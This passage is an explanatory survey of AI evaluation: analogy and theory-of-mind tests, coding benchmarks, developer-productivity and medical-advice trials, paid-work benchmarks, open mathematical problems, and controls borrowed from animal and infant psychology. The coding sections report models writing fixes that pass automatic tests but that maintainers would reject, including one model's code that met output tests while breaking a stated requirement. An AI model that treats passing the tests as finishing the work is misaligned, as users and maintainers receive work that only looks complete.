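Some of the low scores may also be unfair. At a step of two letters, Qwen3.8-27B got 3% and GLM-5.3 got 7% on problems that required repairing a broken sequence. In Webb's study, GPT-4 with code failed all 20 problems of this type, but 16 of its answers followed a valid alternative rule. Long and colleagues accepted only the official answers, so they would have marked such responses wrong.

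The exchange showed that GPT-3's and GPT-4's success with the ordinary alphabet was a poor guide to how they would do with an unfamiliar one, and that failure with the unfamiliar one was not enough to show that they couldn't reason by analogy. It left open how models find their answers. More puzzles of the same kind are unlikely to settle that, and researchers have started to look inside the models instead. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that some parts of a model's early layers convert words or letters into abstract variables, based on how they relate to one another, and that parts of the middle layers then continue the pattern among those variables. If that is right, models do more than retrieve similar examples, at least on some tasks.

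### Popcorn in a chocolate bag

The dispute over theory of mind began with the false-belief test, which psychologists have used on children since the 1980s. In one version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally still believes the marble is there, but a child who considers only where it really is will say the box.

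In another version, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so the correct answer is that the person believes it contains chocolate. Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 false-belief tasks, including some like this. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the tasks for the study, to prevent models from relying on memorised stories. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

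The psychologist Tomer Ullman responded by making the bag transparent. The person can now see the popcorn, so the label should no longer mislead them, but GPT-3.5 often answered as if the bag were opaque. Kosinski's new stories had guarded against exact memorisation, but a model could still use a shortcut. If it has learned the outline of such stories, it can answer "chocolate" whenever the label and the contents differ, regardless of what the person can see.

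Like the reordered alphabet, Ullman's variant requires an extra step, inferring from the word "transparent" that the popcorn is visible. A model that missed this might still be able to reason about beliefs once it knew what the person had seen. But people make this inference so easily that a model that missed it would judge beliefs poorly in ordinary life.

Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested models on a wider range of tasks in 2023 and concluded that they had some theory of mind but relied on shallow patterns that could fail when the stories were altered. James Strachan and colleagues then compared models with people on a large collection of existing tests. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and outperformed them on irony and other indirect speech. Strachan's team also found that adults sometimes fail altered versions of false-belief stories, as Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) note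 in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*. A model's failure on an altered story therefore distinguishes it from people only if people have been tested on the same version and passed.

Models' scores can fall much further when a computer searches for difficult stories. Sahin and colleagues cite work by Sclar and colleagues, who generated stories by varying who enters, leaves, speaks and moves objects. On the stories their search selected, GPT-4o's accuracy was 9% and Llama 3.1 70B's was 0%. These results show that the models can fail badly, but not that they often do, because the search was designed to find failures.

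### Reasoning models and objects in plain view

Models that reason before answering now pass most of the classic tests. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini, and Claude with and without its reasoning mode. All of them got full marks on three Sally-and-Anne stories. Only Grok-3-mini made a mistake when asked what one character thinks another believes. The models were also nearly perfect on stories about lies, jokes and white lies, with a few errors on sarcasm and bluffing.

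Because Ullman's stories were by then public, the researchers wrote new ones on the same principles, two for each of seven types of change. On five of the types, Claude got full marks with its reasoning mode on and 70% with it off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes a label reading "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, then changed its answer when the researchers asked why. Evidently it could work out the answer, but not reliably. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more consistent at finding solutions and probably doesn't give them a new kind of social understanding.

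Every model scored zero on the remaining two types of change, except GPT-5, which got partial credit on one. In one of these stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school. Lin moves the flower onto a suitcase and goes out, and Adu comes back. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. But the flower is on top of the suitcase, not inside it, so Adu should see it there on entering the room.

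Claude's answer looks like the shortcut that Ullman had exposed three years earlier. The researchers instead suggest that the change is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene, which a model trained mostly on text may not do well. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and it has only two stories of each type. No people tried the stories, and some would probably also say that Adu will look on the chest first. Leading models have improved a great deal since GPT-5, so the failures may already be out of date.

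### Beliefs, photographs and Python

Sahin and two colleagues, including Webb, who led the analogy studies, looked inside two models that anyone can download, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma 2 27B, to find out how they solve false-belief stories. They compared these stories with two kinds of problem that don't involve minds. In one, somebody photographs a scene and an object then moves, so the photograph still shows the object in its old place. In the other, a short Python program either copies a list or gives the same list a second name, and then changes the original. The copy keeps the old values, like the photograph or Sally's outdated belief.

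The experiment examined the models' attention heads, small components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Qwen has 1,920 of them. The researchers ran the model on two nearly identical prompts, such as one in which Alice looks away while an object moves and another in which she keeps watching. They copied one head's output from one run into the other, measured how much the model's answer shifted, and repeated this for every head.

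One group of heads, in the middle to later layers, responded to whether a belief still matched the world. Another group, mostly in later layers, retrieved the answer. Largely the same heads tracked outdated photographs and outdated copies in Python. For the heads that detect a mismatch, effects in the belief stories correlated at 0.90 with effects in the Python problems and at 0.76 with effects in the photograph problems.

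The researchers then isolated the signal that these heads produce when a photograph is out of date, and added it while the model was reading a story about beliefs. This pushed the model towards the other answer slightly more strongly than the signal from belief stories did. The signals transferred less well to Python, where the belief-story signal had 36% of the effect of Python's own signal.

This is good evidence that these models aren't merely repeating familiar stories about Sally and Anne, since a program about lists contains no such story. But it also weakens the false-belief test as a measure of theory of mind in models. Psychologists have treated success as a sign that a child understands other minds, and brain scans of adults suggest that one region responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs. But a model can apparently pass by using a general method for keeping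 track of outdated information. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether it also has something specific to beliefs. Both models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. Outsiders can't do the same experiment on the leading commercial models because they can't access the models' internal workings.

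## Whether high scores carry over to real work

A hospital or a software company needs to know whether a model with a high benchmark score will be good at the job, even if no one has settled whether the model reasons by analogy or has a theory of mind. Benchmark tasks usually state what the tester wants, include everything the model needs, and produce an answer that a program can mark. At work, a person may get a vague two-sentence request from a colleague, ask other people what it means, spend a week on it, and find that the customer dislikes the result.

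OpenAI noted in its audit of SWE-bench Pro that people write bug reports to work with other people, often through a long exchange. The report, the eventual fix and its tests therefore don't always form a task that someone could do alone.

### Repairs that pass the tests but that maintainers would reject

SWE-bench Verified counts a repair as correct if it passes hidden tests. In a real open-source project, a maintainer (a programmer responsible for the code) reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 changes written by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 (METR, 2026). All but 31 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

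Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human repairs, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed.

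Some of the rejected changes worked but ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or didn't fix the bug. METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. But the models had only one attempt and got no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work, so METR doesn't regard the result as a limit on what the models could do. The gap is still large for such small jobs. The human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, and Epoch AI describes the benchmark as mainly a test of simple bug fixes.

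The maintainers' verdicts improved from older models to newer ones, as the test scores had. They may have improved about 10 points a year more slowly than the scores, but METR found little reliable evidence of that difference when it looked only at models that had been the best of their time.

### A benchmark based on maintainers' standards

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, has tried to build the maintainer's judgement into a benchmark. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers of 36 projects spent more than 40 hours on each task. These maintainers listed the requirements a change must meet for them to accept it, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. Other criteria, such as readability, only raise or lower the scores of solutions that meet every requirement.

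One task is to write a single function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly wrote code that used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. A user would see no difference, and the code would pass an ordinary test of the program's output. But if a programmer later changed where the function sends its warnings, the first line would go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer had ruled out this approach for that reason.

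Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and more unstated requirements than its predecessor. For example, if a prompt mentions a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, the model should fix both. Cognition contrasts this with a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task whose instructions list the cases the program must handle and specify how much faster it has to run. Scores fell on the new version, much further for some models than for others.

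| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

A buyer who saw only the older scores might have chosen SWE-2, thinking it was nearly as good as Claude Opus 5.5. On the newer version of the benchmark, it scored about half as high. Cognition changed the projects, the task sizes and the marking criteria at the same time, so the table can't show which change caused the difference.

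In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, against 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon. These figures come from Anthropic's own comparison, and Franzen (2026) notes in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Fable ran at a higher reasoning setting than Carbon. The share of changes a maintainer would merge must be at least as high as a model's average score, because a failed solution scores zero and an acceptable one can score less than full marks. By this measure the best model's work is acceptable about half the time or more, on tasks much larger than those in SWE-bench Verified. However, programs and language models judge the solutions, using criteria that the maintainers wrote, and nobody outside Cognition can check the results because the company keeps the tasks private.

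### Whether developers get faster

A model can write good code and still save its user no time, because the user has to explain the task, wait, and check the result. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they worked on. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%. At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified on their own.

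That slowdown estimate is now out of date, but METR has had trouble producing a better one. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and by 4% for 47 new developers. Neither result rules out a slowdown of up to 9%.

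Both speedup estimates from METR's late 2025 experiment are probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so the keenest AI users stayed away. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One wrote that they avoided tasks that take two hours with AI and twenty without. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the same data, gives some support to this concern. It estimates a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on the tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially.

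METR has since tried giving everyone the same task, so that people can't choose their own. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how much faster either makes a person than working without AI. It does suggest that a better model can now make a large practical difference, at least on a task where success is as easy to measure as a program's running time.

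Faster programming may also increase software releases less than expected. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers with AI tools wrote much more code but did not release correspondingly more software. People still have to review the code and decide what is worth releasing.

### Medical advice to the public

An Oxford trial found the widest known gap between how well models perform alone and how useful they are to people. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

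Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models did no better than the control group, naming a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and choosing the right action in less than 44.2%.

The models' medical knowledge was sufficient, so most of the drop in performance must have come from the conversation. People left out symptoms that mattered, and when a model mentioned the right condition among several, they often didn't pick it. Exam questions can't be used to find either problem, because their writers have already selected the important facts and put them in order. The researchers also had language models play the patients, and these simulated patients did better than the real people, so a test using only simulated patients would have missed much of the problem.

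Participants were acting out an illness, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully. The three models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for details the user has left out. Testers would have to repeat the trial with people to find out, since higher scores on medical questions wouldn't show whether they are.

### Two measures of paid work

In autumn 2025, two teams published tests based on paid work and got very different results. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI released *GDPval*, and Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the *Remote Labor Index*.

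| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, from 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects |
| Typical work | Reports, spreadsheets, presentations | 3D models, video, design, architecture, games |
| Average time for a person | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Best first result | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| GPT-5's first result | 38.8% | 1.7% |

In both tests, people compare the model's work with a professional's. GDPval reports the share of comparisons in which experts judged the model's work as good or better. The Remote Labor Index counts the projects in which the model's work would satisfy a reasonable client at least as well as the freelancer's. These standards are similar, so stricter marking alone is unlikely to explain why GPT-5 did more than twenty times as well on GDPval as on the Remote Labor Index.

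Most of the difference must come from something other than the length of the jobs. If a model had a 90% chance of getting through each hour's worth of work without a fatal mistake, it would complete a 7-hour job 48% of the time and a 29-hour job 5% of the time, which is close to the published results. But 29 hours is the average for the Remote Labor Index, and a few very long projects raise it. Half of the projects took a person 11.5 hours or less. The same model would complete at least 30% of those, and so at least 15% of the whole set, well above the published result.

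The most likely cause is the kind of work. A language model can write a report directly, but to produce an animation or a set of architectural drawings it has to operate specialised software and then judge the result by eye. Agents often submitted corrupt files or left out parts of the work ordered. GDPval's tasks also come with a clear request and the necessary files, and require no discussion with a client.

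These scores are about a year old. GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% on GDPval by December 2025, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger. The comparison is still useful because it shows how much the result depends on which jobs the testers collect. In autumn 2025, it was fair to conclude from one test that AI matched professionals on half of their tasks, and from the other that AI could do almost no freelance projects, but neither conclusion was a fair summary of paid work.

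### Research tasks at OpenAI

A company that uses its own models every day can measure how often they succeed at real work instead of relying on a benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

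OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, which makes the trend hard to interpret. If they leave out tasks they consider hopeless, 46% overstates what the agents could do with the whole job. But as the agents improve, researchers probably give them harder tasks, in which case the rise from 23% understates the improvement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concludes from tests of public models that abilities useful for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

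The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. People evidently find agents worth using even when they fail more than half the time, presumably because checking a failed attempt takes less time than doing the task. This is compatible with Hong's finding that no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, because an unreliable assistant can still save a lot of work for someone who can tell when it has gone wrong.

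### Open problems in mathematics

In mathematics, models have done things that no benchmark score gave reason to expect. An open problem has no known solution that could leak into the training data and no answer key whose errors could distort the grading. Shortcuts also help little, because a proof needs more than a plausible last line. Many of the new proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so people only have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem they meant.

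Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November the startup Physical Superintelligence, using an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open question about the limits of quantum computers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, after whom the conjecture is partly named, wrote that experts had gone through the proof and understood it. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours. That proof already existed, but translating it is long and demanding work in real mathematics.

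The Navier–Stokes result did lead to a dispute over whether an idea had leaked. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute matters for credit, but there was no published proof for a model to memorise.

These successes are also hard to dismiss as a few lucky cases. Retraction Watch reported that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, a kind of mistake that a computer check catches. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for such a check, according to the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics.

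### Why the number of attempts matters

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore made progress on about 9% of them (372), and fully solved fewer. Those successes would be equally good evidence that models can do original mathematics if they came from 40,000 problems, because a proof is no less correct when the model fails on other problems. But a mathematician with a new problem wants to know how likely the model is to solve it, and estimating that requires data on the failures as well as the successes.

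The number of tries at each problem also matters, as when testers report the best of an agent's four runs. OpenAI mostly used a single prompt per problem, which makes its result more impressive. But a single prompt can start a lot of computation. The Navier–Stokes proof took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, which is about a century of agent time if all of them ran throughout. A success rate that leaves out this computation is a poor guide to what an ordinary user would get.

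Even a complete count covers only the problems that OpenAI chose. If specialists had left many of the 4,000 alone for lack of interest, the model might do worse on a problem that people had worked on for decades, though the famous results show that it doesn't always.

### Testing on unsolved questions

A benchmark can combine the advantages of open problems with a fixed list that everyone attempts. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites on subjects from mathematics to science fiction. They began with about 3 million unanswered questions on 80 sites. The first filter kept those that were at least two years old, had no answers at all, and had attracted many views and votes. This left 33,916 questions that people apparently cared about and had failed to answer.

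Next, one language model tried to answer each question. A question stayed in the set if a second model judged it to be clear, solvable in principle and objectively answerable, and judged the attempt at most 40% likely to be right. Human reviewers then chose 500 of the 7,685 remaining questions. Some ask for a proof, and others ask for the title of a half-remembered novel from a description of its plot.

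Marking the answers is hard because nobody knows the correct ones. Nie and colleagues use language models as "validators" to look for factual and logical errors and judge each answer several times, and they can require a unanimous verdict. This method relies on the assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing one, as it is with a sudoku. The researchers tested the assumption by comparing the validators' verdicts on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam with the answer key. As models improved, their ability to judge answers rose faster than their ability to produce them.

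Validators can still be wrong, so they only screen the answers. Experts then review the answers that pass on a public website, and a model gets credit for a question once people have confirmed its answer. In the 2025 paper, the best model's answers passed the screening on 75 of the 500 questions (15%), and reviewers had confirmed some of them. That figure is now out of date, but the method is still useful. Solving a question on the list also helps the person who asked it, unlike giving a new answer to an old exam question.

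UQ has weaknesses too. A question with no answer on Stack Exchange may have one in a textbook, which could be in a model's training data. The filter also removed questions that an earlier model seemed able to answer, so the first scores were low by design, as with Humanity's Last Exam. The validators' trial used that exam's faulty answer keys, so a validator would have lost a mark for approving a right answer when the key was wrong. Expert review is slow, and delays can make a model look worse than it is. Lean could replace much of that review for questions in pure mathematics.

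### Fields in which scores have been a good guide

High scores have carried over to real work best in mathematics. Models mastered competition problems first and then began to solve open ones, so the rising scores reflected real ability more than memorised answers. Mathematical work also resembles the tests unusually closely, because the problem is usually precise, the model can work on it alone, and a proof is finished once it passes the check.

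In programming, models with higher test scores also did better when maintainers reviewed their code for METR, but the maintainers judged only about half of the fixes that passed the tests good enough to merge. The gap between passing tests and being usable is likely to be smallest where tests measure nearly everything the user wants, as they do when the goal is to make a program run faster.

Scores on medical questions did not predict how well the public would do with a model's help, at least with the models of 2024. There is less evidence about office and creative work, because few studies have compared the same models' benchmark scores with their performance on real jobs. The results from GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and OpenAI's own staff vary so much across kinds of task that an employer would learn more from trying a model on fifty of the employer's own past assignments, including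 badly explained ones, than from any published average.

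## Test methods borrowed from research on infants and animals

An employer who tries a model on fifty old assignments learns how well it does on assignments like those, but to predict how it will do on different ones, the employer needs some idea of how it gets its answers. Psychologists who study infants and animals have a similar problem, because their subjects can't explain what they are doing and may succeed for a reason that would never occur to an adult. The psychologists therefore rely on controls, which are versions of a test that differ in only one respect, so that a change in the result points to its cause.

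### The horse that watched its questioner

In 1904 a German horse called Clever Hans was famous for solving sums, reading clocks and recognising playing cards, answering by tapping a hoof. Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that Hans could do this even when his trainer was absent, and that an inquiry that year concluded that his abilities were genuine.

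In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes looking for another explanation for the horse's correct answers. Hans's trainer, von Osten, believed the horse's hearing was so acute that he could pick up a question somebody was only thinking. But when Pfungst asked no question at all, Hans tapped the right number just as often. The cue had to be reaching Hans while he tapped, so Pfungst fitted him with large blinders and had the questioner stand either inside or outside his view. Language models that pick the right option without seeing the question raise the same suspicion that something other than the question is giving away the answer.

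Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he couldn't. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort can't explain the failures. Pfungst counted another 11 tests separately because he couldn't tell whether Hans had peeked.

An earlier series with smaller blinders shows why that caution mattered. Hans got 24% right in 25 tests when he definitely couldn't see the questioner, and 72% right in 39 tests when it was doubtful whether he could. Von Osten had counted the doubtful cases as unseen. Combining the two groups gives 53%, which would have suggested that Hans could often answer correctly without seeing anybody.

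Pfungst found that Hans couldn't do arithmetic but was extremely good at reading people. Questioners unknowingly leaned forward slightly when Hans was supposed to start tapping, and jerked their heads up a tiny amount when he reached the right number. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements deliberately, which let him control the horse's answers.

Animal researchers still take precautions against such cues. *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* mentions special apparatus that limits contact between the animal and the experimenter, who usually knows the answer. But Beran (2012) complained in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?* that too many animal studies were still passing peer review without proper controls for accidental cues.

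### Infants, helpers and hinderers

Controls can also be incomplete. In 2007 Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed infants of six and ten months a wooden circle with eyes repeatedly failing to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed the circle to the top, and in another a square pushed it down. Most infants then reached for the triangle. The researchers ran controls to check that infants didn't simply prefer upward movement, and concluded that even babies judge others by how they behave.

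Scarf and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, noticed that the circle bounced up and down when it reached the top but never after the square pushed it down, a difference these controls had missed. They made new versions in which the circle bounced at the top, at the bottom or in both places. Infants tended to choose whichever character appeared in the scene with the bouncing, and they split evenly when both scenes had it.

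Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that infants may need to see the circle looking uphill to understand that it is trying to climb. In Hamlin's experiments, this gaze led infants to prefer the helper. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, attempted a replication with detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure and found that 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper, the number expected by chance. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2024), in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, also found no significant preference in a much larger replication across 37 laboratories.

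The original finding now looks doubtful, but infants may still tell helpers from hinderers. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* used a different scene, involving a ball, and recorded where infants looked instead of what they reached for. It found a preference for helpers and suggests that looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching.

Mitchell tells this story because each team designed an experiment to test a rival explanation of the previous result. That is common in psychology but rare in AI, where conference reviewers tend to dismiss repetitions of earlier work as "incremental".

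### Applying the methods to language models

In *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (2023), Michael Frank, a developmental psychologist at Stanford University who took part in the 37-laboratory study, proposed using such methods on language models. He argues that they can help researchers understand what abstractions lie behind a model's behaviour. He compares the task to meeting an alien intelligence and having to find out whether it shares our concepts, which is roughly what developmental psychologists do with children.

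*Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology* (Ivanova, 2024) turns the idea into 14 guidelines and uses the Winograd Schema Challenge, a 2012 test of common sense, to show why they are needed. In one item, models read "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small" and must say what is too small. By 2020, language models answered over 90% of such items correctly. Elazar and colleagues then deleted the trophy and the suitcase from the sentence, so that models could not reason out the answer, and asked them to choose between the two nouns. The models still did better than chance, so part of their success came from associations between words.

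Ivanova also advises testing people on the exact items and wording that the models get, under the same conditions. Researchers often assume, without checking, that people would do well on a test.

Drawing on research on other species, Burden (2024) argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that the purpose of testing is to predict behaviour outside the test, so a tester has to show that a test works for the kind of subject taking it. A dog, for example, would score zero on a written intelligence test because it can't read, however intelligent it was. Lucy Cheke had a similar concern about general claims based on a single task. Mitchell recommends work by Voudouris and colleagues on applying methods from animal cognition research to AI.

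Mitchell combines these ideas in six principles. The table applies them to the invented LegalReason benchmark, on which a model answered 440 of 500 questions correctly.

| Principle | What a tester of LegalReason would do |
|---|---|
| Watch for your own tendency to see human traits | Not assume that fluent legal prose comes with a lawyer's other skills |
| Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run controls | Remove the facts of each case and see whether the model still picks the right option |
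| Vary the items | Change names, wording and the order of options |
| Be curious about mechanisms | Ask for the legal rule as well as the answer |
| Separate performance from competence | Retest failures with a simpler answer format or more room to reason |
| Study failures and accept negative results | Read all 60 wrong answers, and publish even if the hypothesis fails |

Mitchell uses a photograph of a monkey to illustrate the danger of attributing human traits to nonhumans. The monkey appears to be smiling, but in its species the expression means terror. To show why errors are worth studying, she cites *Embers of Autoregression*, which traced puzzling mistakes to models' preference for likely text.

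### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

Mitchell's group tried several of these principles on puzzles related to ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each ARC puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. François Chollet created ARC to measure humanlike reasoning with basic ideas such as objects, numbers and shapes. In 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88%, which Chollet called a breakthrough.

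In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models had found the ideas the puzzles were built around. They used ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 tasks covering 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". They asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for both the finished grid and the rule behind it. For comparison, they took people's answers and rules from an earlier study, whose online participants saw the tasks as pictures. The models saw the tasks either as pictures or as text in which a digit from 0 to 9 stood for each colour. In some runs, the models could also write and run Python programs.

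| Solver | Text | Pictures | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | not tested | 73.0% | not tested |

On text, o3 slightly outscored people. The researchers read the rules and sorted them into three groups: those that captured the intended idea, those that fit the examples in some other way, and those that didn't fit the examples. In one task, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Four solvers described the rule as follows.

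| Solver | Stated rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Remove the top object and the bottom object | Intended |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the highest and lowest coloured regions | Intended |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two | Fits the examples, but unintended |
| o3 | Remove every shape of the smallest size | Doesn't fit the examples |

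Gemini's rule relied on the digits that stand for colours, which are supposed to be arbitrary. It happened to fit the examples but gave the wrong final grid.

An unintended rule can also give the right grid. In another task, the solver has to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appear least often and pick the one with the second-lowest number. In an invented row of colours numbered 2, 5 and 8, both rules give 5. If the row is 5, 2, 8, the middle colour is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 5.

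With text and Python, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, as did about 27% of Gemini's, 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. The human figure is a little too low for a fair comparison, because people gave no rule, or one too unclear to classify, for nearly a fifth of their correct grids. Excluding those grids raises it to 9%, still well below any model's.

On picture tasks, by contrast, accuracy understated how often the models found the intended rule. With Python, o3 stated the rule for 40.0% of the tasks but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. Gemini stated it for 23.5% and produced the right grid for 5.8%. The models often understood the rule but got the size of the grid wrong or put an object slightly out of place.

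The published percentages imply that o3 stated the intended rule for about 57% of tasks in text form. Its accuracy on finished grids was 46 points lower with pictures than with text (29.2% against 75.6%), but its rate of stating the intended rule was only 17 points lower. Most of the gap in grid accuracy therefore seems to come from trouble reading and reproducing the grids, not from failing to find the rule.

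### How far to trust the stated rules

People classified the rules by hand, and whether a rule counts as intended or unintended is partly a matter of opinion. When four team members independently classified 192 rules, each pair agreed on 85% of them on average. This much disagreement could shift the percentages somewhat, but is unlikely to explain a threefold difference between o3 and people.

The rule a model states may also not be the method it used. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the grid that came with it in more than 90% of cases, including cases where the grid was wrong, but a match doesn't show that the model used the rule to find its answer. The rules also varied between runs. When the researchers ran a sample of 48 items three times, each model's rule fell in the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. The overall percentages were stable,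 so they are more informative than any single example.

A difference in format also weakens the comparison with people. People saw colours and couldn't have used the digits that the models were given. This goes against Ivanova's advice to test both under the same conditions. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take some of the same shortcuts if they worked from text, but reply that others had cited high scores on this text format as evidence of humanlike abstraction. That is a fair answer to those claims, but it leaves open how much of the difference in rules between people and models comes from the format.

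An unintended rule may still be a good one. Beger and colleagues don't count such rules as errors, and they note that ways of reasoning unlike a person's can be valuable in science. One way to judge a rule is to try it on a new grid. The study's figures for text with Python imply that o3 got the final grid right about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the examples. This test favours the intended rules, because the answer key is based on them. Even so, there is good reason to prefer a model that finds the intended rule if the aim is to continue a pattern as a person would.

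These models date from 2025, but the team also ran a small follow-up on the newer GPT-5.2. Replacing the digits with symbols such as "?" and "&" lowered its accuracy on the public ARC puzzles from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. The researchers suspect that training on ARC had fitted the model to the digits, but they didn't check whether symbols might be harder for a model to process for some unrelated reason.

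### When a test hides a capability

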